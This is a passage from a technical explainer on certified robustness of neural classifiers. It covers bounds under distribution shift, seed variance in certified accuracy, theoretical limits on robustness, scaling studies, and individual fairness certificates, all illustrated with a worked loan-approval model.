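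Some tasks can still need far more data for robust learning. Yin and colleagues cite a 2018 result that telling apart two round clusters of points in d dimensions takes a fixed number of examples in ordinary learning but about √d in robust learning. The 2026 results are consistent with this because they compare the hardest distributions, and these clusters are unusually easy for an ordinary learner. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether similar votes would reduce overfitting in adversarially trained networks. For a network in use today, a fresh test set gives a far better bound than any of these theorems.

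### When the population changes

A test-set bound holds only for the population the test set came from. If that population changes, a Lipschitz constant can limit how much the error increases. The *Wasserstein-1 distance* between two populations is the smallest average distance that members of one would have to move to turn it into the other. If every applicant's debt rises by 0.02 on the lender's scale, the distance is 0.02. It is also 0.02 if debt rises by 0.2 for one applicant in ten.

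Now pair each member of the old population with a member of the new one. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the input, the two losses in a pair differ by at most L times the distance between the members. Averaging over the pairs, and choosing the pairing with the smallest average distance W₁, gives

new mean loss ≤ old mean loss + L·W₁.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives this bound from Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. The loan model's ℓ∞ constant is 4, and the loss log(1 + e^(−F)) never changes faster than the score F. At a distance of 0.02, the mean loss among applicants who would repay can therefore rise by at most 4 × 0.02 = 0.08.

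L has to hold over the whole input space, because a small average distance still lets a few applicants move a long way. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, points out that a common substitute for L, based on the slopes at the data points, is accurate only for very small shifts and isn't an upper bound.

The loss must also be Lipschitz, but the error rate isn't, because it jumps at the decision threshold. The lender can instead use a loss that is 1 for wrong decisions and falls linearly to 0 as the score moves a distance γ to the correct side. This loss is never below the error rate, and its Lipschitz constant is L/γ. With γ = 0.5 the constant is 8, so the same shift raises the average loss by at most 0.16.

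Certificates also give a bound that doesn't need L. If W₁ is 0.002, at most 4% of the pairs can be more than 0.05 apart. In the remaining pairs, a certificate at radius 0.05 for the old applicant also covers the new one. The error rate in the new population is therefore at most the old robust error plus 4 percentage points, or 37.9% if the earlier bound of 33.9% was for this radius.

Both arguments assume that the two members of each pair have the same true class. This can fail in a recession, when people with unchanged incomes and debts may default more often, raising the error rate even though the inputs are the same. Chu allows for this by adding κ times the change in the label to the distance. If the model's outputs never exceed M in size, the larger of L and M/κ replaces L.

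Finally, the lender has to know the distance, which is hard to measure when there are many input values. Chu notes that the distance between a sample of n inputs and its population shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of values in each input. For a million images of 784 pixels, that factor is 0.98, so the sample is hardly closer to its population than a single image would be. For images, the distance is therefore usually an assumption about how large a shift might be. Testing on labelled data from the new population gives a better bound, but a lender may wait years to learn who repaid.

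*Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratia and Weller, 2023) uses the same approach to certify fairness for all populations within a given distance of the observed sample.

### Variation between training seeds

A test-set bound applies to one trained network. Retraining the same design with a different random seed, which changes things like the initial weights and the order of the examples, produces a different network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustance Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) measured how much certified results vary between such networks.

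The researchers trained ten small residual networks to classify MNIST digits and ten to detect frost in images of the Martian surface. The networks in each group differed only in their random seed. They were trained in the ordinary way, without any robustness method, until test accuracy reached 99.4% for the digits or 84% for the Mars images. The researchers then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image, and compared each network's results on the first 50 images with those on the other 50.

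| Data | ℓ∞ radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

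The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.06 points for MNIST and 0.2 for the Mars images. The spread in certified accuracy on MNIST is so large partly because of the radii chosen. Mean certified accuracy falls by almost 60 points between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, so a difference of about 0.001 in the networks' typical certified radius would explain most of the spread. Some of the spread may also reflect how easy each network is to verify, since a timeout counts as a failure.

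Le and Cao take the weaker correlations for the Mars images as a sign that a seed that does well by chance may not do well on new data. But with only 50 images in each half, chance could also hide real differences of about six points between networks.

They also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, including the one on LipNeXt. None reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement in each ranged from 2 to 9.85 points, below the largest standard deviation on either dataset. Two things weaken this comparison. The standard deviation of 11.8 on Mars is the highest of six radii, and at the other five it was between 4.9 and 6.3. The surveyed papers also propose methods for making networks robust or easier to certify, and networks trained that way may vary much less. The study therefore doesn't show that the published improvements are due to chance, but nobody can rule out chance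 without repeated training runs.

If results have a standard deviation of 6 points across seeds, the difference between two methods with one trained network each has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, so a 5-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference in a standard test at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 23 networks per method. A larger test set can't replace the extra training runs, because it only makes the measurements of the same two networks more precise.

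The lender's own bound is unaffected, because it applies to the network the lender will use. Le and Cao object to picking the most robust seed because it amounts to tuning on the test set. The lender can avoid this by choosing the seed on one set of applicants and computing the bound on another.

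## How much robustness a task allows

If the robust error of the lender's model is too high, a different model might do better, but on some tasks no model can meet the requirement, however much data and computation go into training it. Theorems that prove such limits depend on assumptions about the models, the data or both, and most of the disagreement is over whether real tasks satisfy those assumptions.

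### Linear and quadratic classifiers

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved limits on robustness for two simple families of models. They defined a classifier's robustness ρ as the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest point where the prediction flips.

The first result covers linear classifiers, which score an input by w·x + b and choose between two classes by the sign of the score. It assumes that no input is longer than M, that the classes are equally common, and that |b| is at most M‖w‖, which excludes classifiers that give every input the same answer. If m₁ and m₂ are the average inputs of the two classes and R is the ordinary error, then

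ρ ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₂‖ + 4MR.

The distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. If the classifier makes no mistakes, scores are positive in one class and negative in the other, so the average distance is half the gap between the two classes' mean scores, divided by ‖w‖. That gap equals w·(m₁ − m₂), which is at most ‖w‖·‖m₁ − m₂‖. The last term accounts for mistakes, each of which can add at most 4M.

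An accurate linear classifier therefore can't be robust if the class averages are close together. For example, suppose images of 2 by 2 pixels contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. Line pixels are 1 and the others 0, with 0.05 added to every pixel in the vertical class and subtracted from every pixel in the horizontal class. Adding up the pixels separates the classes perfectly, but the class averages differ only in brightness, so an accurate linear classifier's ρ is at most 0.1. A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixels, can detect the direction of the line instead, and its ρ is 0.71.

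Quadratic classifiers have a separate limit on their robustness, which depends on how much the average products of pixel pairs differ between the classes. For the line images, this limit is at least 2.19, which is too large to be informative because every line image is within 1.49 of the all-zero image. Every classifier of this kind gives the all-zero image a score of exactly 0, which puts it on the decision boundary.

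Fawzi and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to tell handwritten fours from fives, with every image scaled to length 1. A linear model had 7.0% test error, and an attack needed an average change of 0.08 to flip its answer. The most flexible model had 0.5% error, and the attack needed an average change of 0.32. A more flexible model can thus avoid a limit that applies to one family of models, and a limit on every model has to come from the data.

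### Data from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator turns a list z of d independent standard Gaussian numbers into an image, and that all images arise this way. In the simplest version, the generator has a Lipschitz constant L, so moving z by 1 changes the image by at most L. The classifier can be any function at all, provided it doesn't give the same answer for more than half of the images. At least

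1 − √(π/2)·e^(−η²/(2L²))

of the images then lie within η of another generated image that gets a different prediction. For η = 2L, this is 1 − 1.253 × 0.135, or 83%. A more exact version of the theorem gives 95% for two equally common predictions and 99.5% for ten.

The proof relies on the concentration of Gaussian data. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" for half of the images. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a set of z values has probability 1/2, the points within a distance of 2 from it have a probability of at least Φ(2), or 97.7%. The z values of the "not cat" images form such a set, so at most 2.3% of all images are classified as "cat" and are more than 2 away in z from every "not cat" image. The same bound holds for the "not cat" images, so at least 95.4% of all images are within 2 in z of an image with the other answer. The generator turns a distance of 2 in z into a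 distance of at most 2L between images.

A distance of 2 is short in high dimensions because a typical z has a length of about √d, which is 10 for d = 100 and 100 for d = 10,000. If L is 1 and images are about as long as their z, the change that suffices for 83% of images is a fifth of the image's length for d = 100 and a fiftieth for d = 10,000.

The limit also applies to changes that lead outside the generated images, because allowing more changes can't increase the distance to a different prediction. But if a classifier first replaces its input with the nearest generated image, its robustness to arbitrary changes is at least half its robustness within the generated images.

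The theorem doesn't depend on the true classes, so it also applies to human judgement. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes can't fool people, no smooth generator with a large d can describe natural images.

They also estimated the limit for real datasets, using a trained generator with d = 100. On CIFAR-10, a change of at most 10% of the average image length is enough to change the prediction for at least a quarter of the images. For a uniformly mid-grey image, that would be 2.8 in ℓ2, more than five times the commonly tested radius of 0.5. Actual networks were far more fragile. An attack flipped a quarter of an adversarially trained network's predictions with changes of 0.2% of the image length, and ordinary networks needed only about 0.02%. This limit therefore doesn't explain why current networks are so easy to fool, and it leaves a lot of room for more robust ones.

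### Well-separated classes

A generator with a finite L can't leave a gap between classes. Because z can move continuously between any two values, the images form one connected set, so some images with different predictions must be arbitrarily close together. Real classes may well have gaps between them. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets.

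| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Every distance in the table is more than twice the usual perturbation radius, so no two perturbation sets from different classes overlap.

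They then prove that if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier makes no errors on inputs changed by less than r. This classifier measures the distance from its input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An unchanged input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. A change smaller than r moves each of these distances by less than r, so the input's own class is still the closest.

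Building this classifier would require knowing every input that could ever occur. The theorem proves that a robust classifier exists, but not that training can find one. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured samples, while the theorem concerns the whole distribution.

That second gap matters a lot when inputs have many values. If 60,000 CIFAR-10-sized images of random noise are labelled at random, almost certainly every pair of them will differ by more than 0.9 in at least one colour value, so the classes will look even better separated than those of MNIST. Yet no classifier could do better than chance on new images from this source. Separation in a sample is therefore weak evidence that a task allows both accuracy and robustness.

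### Overlapping classes

Where classes overlap, some error is unavoidable even without any change to the input. The *Bayes error* is the lowest ordinary error any classifier can reach. Suppose two classes are equally common, with one class's inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other's from 0.8 to 1.8. Between 0.8 and 1, both classes are equally likely, so any answer is wrong half the time. This interval holds 20% of all inputs, so the Bayes error is 0.10.

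Requiring robustness at radius 0.1 doubles the unavoidable error from 0.10 to 0.20. Pair each input x of the first class between 0.6 and 1 with the input x + 0.2 of the second class. The perturbation sets of the two inputs share the midpoint, where a classifier can give only one answer, so every pair contains at least one error. The pairs cover 40% of each class, so the robust error of any classifier is at least 0.20. A threshold at 0.9 achieves this minimum. The minimum robust error at radius ε is 0.10 + ε for radii up to 0.4, where it reaches 0.50, the same as for a constant answer.

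The lender can apply the same argument to its records. Suppose that among 1,000 past applicants it finds 140 pairs in which one person repaid, the other defaulted, and the two are within 2ε of each other. If nobody belongs to two pairs, every model makes at least 140 robust errors on this sample. This includes the model with the lowest robust error on the population. Because that model doesn't depend on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. With 95% confidence, its robust error is at least 14% − 3.9% = 10.1%, so no model can meet the lender's requirement of 10%.

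When inputs have thousands of values, hardly any two examples are close enough to pair. Yang and colleagues cite studies that applied optimal transport, a general form of this pairing, to standard image datasets and found a minimum robust error of zero at the usual radii. As with the noise images, a minimum error of zero on a sample doesn't show that a robust classifier exists for the population.

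Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimate the distribution instead of pairing examples. They first blur it by moving each input to a random point in its perturbation set while keeping its label, and prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. A random change can't do more damage than the worst one, so the Bayes error of the blurred data is a valid lower bound on robust error. On two synthetic datasets with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% (Moons) and from 5.39% to 9.66% (Chan). But the bound can be weak, and for the two overlapping intervals it stays at 0.10, half the true value.

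Their main figures come from a stronger formula. It counts every blurred input within ε of the boundary of the best classifier for the blurred data as an error, then adds the unavoidable errors elsewhere. For the overlapping intervals, it correctly gives 0.20. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, it gives a maximum certified robust accuracy of 67.49%; the best published result was then 62.84%. For Moons, the maximum is 85.72%, and their own network reached 84.24%.

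But the formula isn't a valid limit for every task, because the most robust classifier may not have that boundary. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the true class is "default" only between 0.44 and 0.56, and the radius is 0.1. After blurring, "default" is still the more likely class in that interval, so the formula counts every input between 0.34 and 0.66 as an error, which is 32% of all inputs. A classifier that always answers "repay" has a robust error of 12%.

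The same problem affects one of the published figures. On Chan, which has two classes, the network's certified robust accuracy was 32.35%. Zhang and Sun report that their limits exceed the networks' results by at most 7.1 percentage points, so the limit for Chan is below 40%. But a classifier that always gives the more common of the two answers is robustly correct at least 50% of the time, which is more than the limit allows.

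The CIFAR-10 figure also depends on estimating how images are distributed over 3,072 dimensions from a limited sample, so it is better read as a rough estimate than as a proven maximum. The best interval-trained network now has a certified accuracy of 66.0% at this radius, and a result above 67.49% would refute the figure.

In their work on probabilistic robustness, Zhang and Sun prove that the highest achievable accuracy rises with the tolerance κ, the small share of changes that may alter the answer. In the overlapping-intervals example, a threshold at 0.9 fails on 20% of inputs when no change may alter the answer, and on 18% when up to a tenth of the changes may.

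### Whether robustness costs accuracy

A limit on robustness doesn't by itself imply a trade-off with ordinary accuracy. For the two overlapping intervals, the threshold at 0.9 minimises both ordinary and robust error. But when the true class alternated between short intervals, the perfectly accurate classifier had a robust error of 100%, higher than that of a constant classifier.

The best-known argument for an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness is an example by Tsipras and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues discuss in detail. One feature gives the right class most of the time, and many others are each weakly correlated with the class. Suppose the first feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class for 95% of inputs. Another 900 features are Gaussian with variance 1 and an average of 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other. Adding up the weak features classifies 99.9% of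 inputs correctly, but an ℓ∞ change of 0.2 can reverse the average of every weak feature, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, because a change of 0.2 can't turn +1 into −1. In this task, accuracy above 95% has to come from features that an attacker can reverse.

Yang and colleagues reply that the example only works if the radius is at least as large as the distance between the weak features' averages, and that its classes overlap. In the image datasets they measured, the radius is much smaller than the distance between classes. They attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods, which overfit. Under attack, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 50 percentage points more accurate on training data than on test data, a gap much like the one Yin and colleagues cite.

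If overfitting causes the loss of accuracy, reducing overfitting should recover some of it. One way to do this is dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, dropout raised one robust method's accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4% and its ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, compared with 96.7% for an ordinary network with dropout. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network with dropout had an ordinary accuracy of 86.4%, still more than seven points below the ordinary network. Better training closes part of the gap, but these experiments can't show whether it could close the rest.

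*VanillaBench* compared robust models from its 2026 collection with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust ones were still substantially less accurate. The exception was the CIFAR-10 track with ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, where some robust models matched the ordinary reference. This suggests that the loss of accuracy depends on the perturbation set.

### The law of robustness

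Model size may also limit robustness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result about models that fit noisy training data very closely. It has three assumptions:

- The model has p parameters of limited size, and its output changes smoothly as they change.
- The inputs, scaled to a length of about 1, satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average for almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, and a mixture of such distributions also qualifies.
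- The labels contain noise with variance σ² that the inputs can't predict.

For n training examples with d values each, with high probability, every p-parameter model of this kind whose mean squared training error is at least a fixed amount below σ² has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at least about √(nd/p), ignoring constants and logarithms. Fitting the examples while keeping the Lipschitz constant small therefore takes about nd parameters, compared with roughly n to fit them at all.

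The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are random, +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L can't be near +1 for many inputs and near −1 for many others. Its chance of fitting all n labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). The chance that at least one of N functions fits is at most N times that bound. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so a good fit is very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L².

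CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. By this rule, a network with 1.5 million parameters that fits the noise would have a Lipschitz constant about ten times as large as one with 154 million. The rule is close to the best possible, because placing one smooth bump around each training example fits the data with n(d + 1) parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, but stressed that the comparison is speculative. Because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, Bubeck and Sellke replaced d with an effective dimension of 15 to 150. The law then predicts that a robust model needs one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning predicts 10 to 100 billion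 parameters. The largest LipNeXt model has only two billion, so its modest certified accuracy neither confirms nor refutes this prediction.

*Does Order Matter* cites later work that extends the law from squared error to a broad family of losses, including the common classification losses. But *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that on general distributions, about n parameters may be enough instead of nd. For bounded data without isoperimetry, one known lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grows only as n^(1/d). With CIFAR-10's n and d, that factor is 1.004, so the bound hardly restricts the Lipschitz constant.

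A model can also avoid the law's limit by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. The law gives only a necessary condition, so a model with enough parameters can still be fragile.

### What training has achieved

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of how robustness grows with scale. Its best network classified 74% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, three percentage points above the previous record. Training used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The robust models that *VanillaBench* compared in 2026 reach 27% to 64% on the same task.

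This figure is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Sun's limit of 67.49%, which applies to a radius only a quarter as large. The two are compatible only if AutoAttack missed errors on at least 6.5% of all test images.

To estimate what more scale could achieve, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

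where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E remains however large they become. In their version, B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are. Even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images, the fitted curve levels off at about 90% accuracy under attack.

In a small study, the researchers showed people attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images is also around 90%. The attack had changed about 10% of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. Robust error counts a sensible answer on these images as a mistake. A better model can't remove this part of the error, but a perturbation set that excludes such changes could.

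Reaching 90% by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024. That is up to a billion times the computation behind the 74% result, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. It also assumes the same kind of network and the same training method. The predicted plateau therefore applies to current methods, and a more efficient method could reach it with much less computation.

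## Turning a robustness bound into a fairness guarantee

So far, x′ has mostly stood for a changed version of one applicant's record, but it can also be another applicant's record. A bound on how far the output can move between x and x′ then limits how differently the model treats the two people. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar outputs.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues gave this idea its standard mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). A decision rule M gives each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, M(x), and a similarity metric d gives the distance between any two people for the task. The rule is individually fair if

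D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair of people,

where D is a distance between distributions. With only two outcomes, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the two approval probabilities. Two applicants at distance 0.1 may then have chances of 60% and 50%, but not 65% and 50%.

### From a Lipschitz condition to ε and δ

This is a Lipschitz condition with a constant of 1 and a similarity metric in place of the norm. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, write it with an arbitrary constant L, which only changes the scale of the metric. For a model that outputs a score F, the condition becomes

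|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′).

If two people are within ε of each other, the right-hand side is at most L·ε, so their scores differ by at most δ = L·ε.

*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane et al., 2022) defines individual fairness in this ε-δ form. Apart from the choice of distance, this is the same requirement as (ε, δ)-global robustness.

A model can meet the ε-δ form at one value of ε without being Lipschitz. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, the score may jump by 0.4 between two applicants whose incomes differ by one dollar. The Lipschitz condition would allow almost no difference between their scores.

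The loan model has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 4, so applicants within 0.1 of each other on both income and debt differ by at most 0.4 in score. The applicants at (0.8, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.4) differ by exactly this much, with scores of 0.5 and 0.1.

### Similar scores, different decisions

As with global robustness, a bound on scores doesn't guarantee that similar applicants near the threshold get the same yes-or-no decision. The lender still approves the applicant at (0.7, 0.4), who scores 0.1, and declines the one at (0.65, 0.45), who scores −0.1.

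The definition by Dwork and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing probabilities. Suppose the lender approves with probability 0.5 + F/2, limited to the range from 0 to 1. This probability changes by at most 2 times the ℓ∞ distance, so the rule is individually fair under a metric equal to twice that distance. The two applicants near the threshold now have approval chances of 55% and 45%. The random draw can still approve one and refuse the other, and the applicant at (0.8, 0.3), whom the lender used to approve every time, now has a 25% risk of refusal. A lender that uses the score to set an interest rate needs no random draw, because similar scores lead directly to similar treatment.

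The size of δ also depends on the scale of the scores. If the lender divides every score by 1,000, the bound for ε = 0.1 falls from 0.4 to 0.0004, but every applicant still gets the same decision. A small δ is therefore evidence of equal decisions only if scores are typically much further than δ from the threshold.

### When group membership is an input

Now suppose the lender adds a group attribute s, which is 0 or 1, with a weight of −0.6:

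G(x₁, x₂, s) = F(x₁, x₂) − 0.6·s.

The lender approves an applicant at (0.8, 0.3) with s = 0, who scores 0.5, but refuses an otherwise identical applicant with s = 1, who scores −0.1. The same happens to any two applicants who differ only in s and for whom F is above 0 and at most 0.6.

The robustness certificates for both applicants are still correct. Changing income and debt by less than 0.125 can't make the first applicant lose the loan, and changing them by less than 0.025 can't get the second applicant approved. Both certificates assume that s stays fixed. Including s in the ℓ∞ distance wouldn't help, because the two applicants would then be 1 apart, far outside any small radius. The Lipschitz constant would be 4.6, so the bound would allow their scores to differ by up to 4.6.

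A similarity metric for this task must assign distance zero to records that differ only in s, which makes it a pseudometric. If d is the larger of the differences in income and debt, the two applicants are at distance zero, so the Lipschitz condition requires equal scores. The model gives them different scores and therefore violates the condition for every finite L. In the ε-δ form, the smallest valid δ is 4ε + 0.6. The applicants at (0.8, 0.3) with s = 0 and (0.7, 0.4) with s = 1 reach this limit at ε = 0.1, since their scores of 0.5 and −0.5 differ by 1. Removing s from the model reduces the smallest valid δ to 4ε.

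### Where the metric comes from

Experts can define a similarity metric by writing their judgement down as rules. In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020), a regulator might call two people similar if all their categorical features except race are equal and each numerical feature differs by at most a stated tolerance. Rules can also vary with the person, as in an example that allows an age difference of 2.6 years when both people are younger than 37 and 5.3 years when both are older. People can read and dispute such rules, but Ruoss and colleagues warn that even a careful regulator may unconsciously build bias into them.

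Another approach is to learn the metric from data. Removing the sensitive attribute s doesn't remove all information about group membership, because other features may be correlated with s. Wicker and colleagues describe a weighted norm that gives each remaining feature a weight of 1/|ρ|, where ρ is its correlation with s. A feature with a correlation of 0.5 gets a weight of 2, and one with a correlation of 0.05 gets a weight of 20. Differences in a feature closely tied to group membership therefore add less to the distance than equal differences in a weakly correlated feature.

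Benussi and colleagues also use a *Mahalanobis distance*,

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ S (x − x′)),

where the matrix S determines how much each combination of features counts. They train a simple model to predict the sensitive attribute from the other features. The weights of this model point in the directions that reveal group membership, and S removes those directions, so differences along them cost nothing.

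This can remove information the task needs, because what it removes depends only on what predicts the group. Suppose that in the lender's data, one group has lower incomes and higher debts, and the learned direction is an equal fall in income and rise in debt. Every entry of S is then 0.5, and the distance is the absolute change in the sum of income and debt, divided by √2. The applicants at (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8) are therefore at distance zero, although the loan model scores them 0.5 and −0.5. A score that meets the Lipschitz condition under this metric could depend only on that sum, which is a poor guide to whether someone can repay.

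A third source is a causal model, which describes how each feature arises from its causes and an independent background variable. Ehyaei and colleagues give an example with gender G (1 for men, 0 for women), education E and income I. In one model, the three are independent. In the other,

E = G + U_E and I = G + 2E + U_I,

where U_E and U_I stand for a person's own talents. Take a man with E = 1 and I = 1. If the features are independent, he would have had the same education and income as a woman. In the second model, his background variables are U_E = 0 and U_I = −2, so as a woman he would have had E = 0 and I = −2. A metric that adds up the differences in education and income puts these two versions of the same person at distance 0 under the first model and 4 under the second.

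Ehyaei and colleagues therefore require the distance between a person and these counterfactual "twins" to be zero, and small interventions on other features to produce small distances. They prove that any such distance that also obeys the triangle inequality depends only on the background variables of the non-sensitive features, so one can compare people by working out U_E and U_I for each.

The causal metric gives a different answer from ignoring the group attribute. In the second model, a woman with E = 1 and I = 1 has U_E = 1 and U_I = −1. Her distance from the man with the same education and income is 1 + 1 = 2, so they aren't equals under this metric. The reasoning is that she achieved the same result despite a disadvantage. A lender has to choose between these two comparisons before asking for a proof.

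### Certificates for one person at a time

Given a metric, the easiest guarantee to obtain is a local one, which covers everyone similar to one particular person. Ruoss and colleagues split the work between a data producer, who trains an encoder that turns each record into a list of numbers, and a data consumer, who trains a classifier on those lists. The producer alternates between searching for similar people whose lists are far apart and adjusting the encoder to bring those lists closer together.

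To certify a decision about x, the producer uses mixed-integer programming to find the smallest ℓ∞ ball around x's list that contains the lists of all people similar to x. The consumer then proves that its classifier gives the same answer everywhere in that ball. This proof is an ordinary robustness certificate, and the consumer can produce it without the original record or the similarity rule.

For the lender, the encoder could drop s and pass on x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1. The applicant at (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0.5, 0.1). If similar people differ by at most 0.05 in income and debt, their encoded lists differ by at most 0.1 in each entry. The lowest score in that range is 2·0.4 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the lender approves them all. If the tolerance is 0.1 instead, the radius grows to 0.2 and the lowest score is −0.1. The certificate then fails even though the lender would still approve everyone,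 because passing on only a radius loses information, as interval bounds do.

In the experiments, the encoder had at most one hidden layer of 20 units, and the classifier was a logistic regression. The table shows results for a rule that tolerates differences of up to 0.3 standard deviations in each numerical feature and ignores one or more categorical features, such as gender or race. It compares ordinary training with fair training and includes the accuracy of always predicting the more common answer. All figures are percentages.

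| Task | Constant answer | Accuracy, ordinary / fair | Certified people, ordinary / fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000 | 75.4 | 83.3 / 81.3 | 47.5 / 97.6 |
| COMPAS: reoffending | 55.6 | 65.6 / 63.7 | 30.9 / 75.6 |
| Crime: violent crime in a community | 50.4 | 84.4 / 81.5 | 6.2 / 63.3 |
| German: credit risk | 71.0 | 76.0 / 70.0 | 68.0 / 95.5 |
| Health: ten-year mortality | 68.0 | 80.7 / 80.7 | 24.7 / 97.3 |
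| Law School: passing the bar exam | 73.7 | 84.4 / 84.5 | 11.6 / 28.9 |

With fair training, many more people can be certified, though accuracy usually falls by two or three points. But on the German credit data, the fair model is less accurate than a model that gives everyone the same answer, which would be perfectly fair by this definition. The certified share is therefore hard to judge without knowing how accurate a constant answer would be. The share for Law School is low partly because fairness had a small weight in training on that task.

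Computing a certificate took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds per person on average, so a lender could compute one for each application. The guarantee covers a pair of future applicants only after the lender has certified at least one of them.

### Guarantees for every pair

A global guarantee covers all pairs of possible people in advance. Benussi and colleagues search all pairs of inputs within ε of each other for the largest difference in output. They enclose each activation function between piecewise-linear functions and solve the resulting optimization problem by mixed-integer programming. The solver keeps a lower and an upper limit on the answer as it runs, so the upper limit is valid even if the solver stops early.

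The fairness bound must also include the final sigmoid, which turns a score into a probability. A robustness verifier can ignore the sigmoid because it never changes which side of the threshold a score is on. Fairness requires it because the same difference in score can produce different gaps in probability. Scores of −0.2 and 0.2 give probabilities 10 percentage points apart, while scores of 1.2 and 1.6 give probabilities only 6 points apart.

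For a Mahalanobis distance, the method replaces the ellipsoid of similar people with a box around it, aligned with the ellipsoid's axes. This is sound because the box contains every similar pair. But if 25 directions count equally, the corners of the box are at a distance of 5ε from its center, so the bound can be much larger than necessary.

Benussi and colleagues trained networks without the sensitive features and tested them on the Adult, German and Crime data and on a set of 30,000 credit card customers. The networks had one to four layers of 8 to 64 units. For ε of 0.25 and above, the certified difference in probability exceeded 0.5 for every network. A true difference that large would put two similar people on opposite sides of a 50% threshold, but the certified value is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that such a pair exists.

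They then used the solver to train for fairness. For each training example, the solver finds the similar person whose output differs most, and the loss penalises that difference. On Adult, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units reached a certified difference of 0.0007. The same network trained with SenSR, an earlier method that searches for such people by following gradients, reached 0.042. Training with the solver took nine hours.

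Because this small bound covers every pair, it adds up step by step along a chain of people. At ε = 0.2, two people who are 2 apart and differ only in continuous features are ten steps apart, so their probabilities differ by at most 0.7 percentage points. The network therefore makes little use of those features, although its decisions could still differ if many probabilities lie close to 50%. In these experiments, solver-based training slightly improved balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, but networks without fairness training had clearly higher ordinary accuracy.

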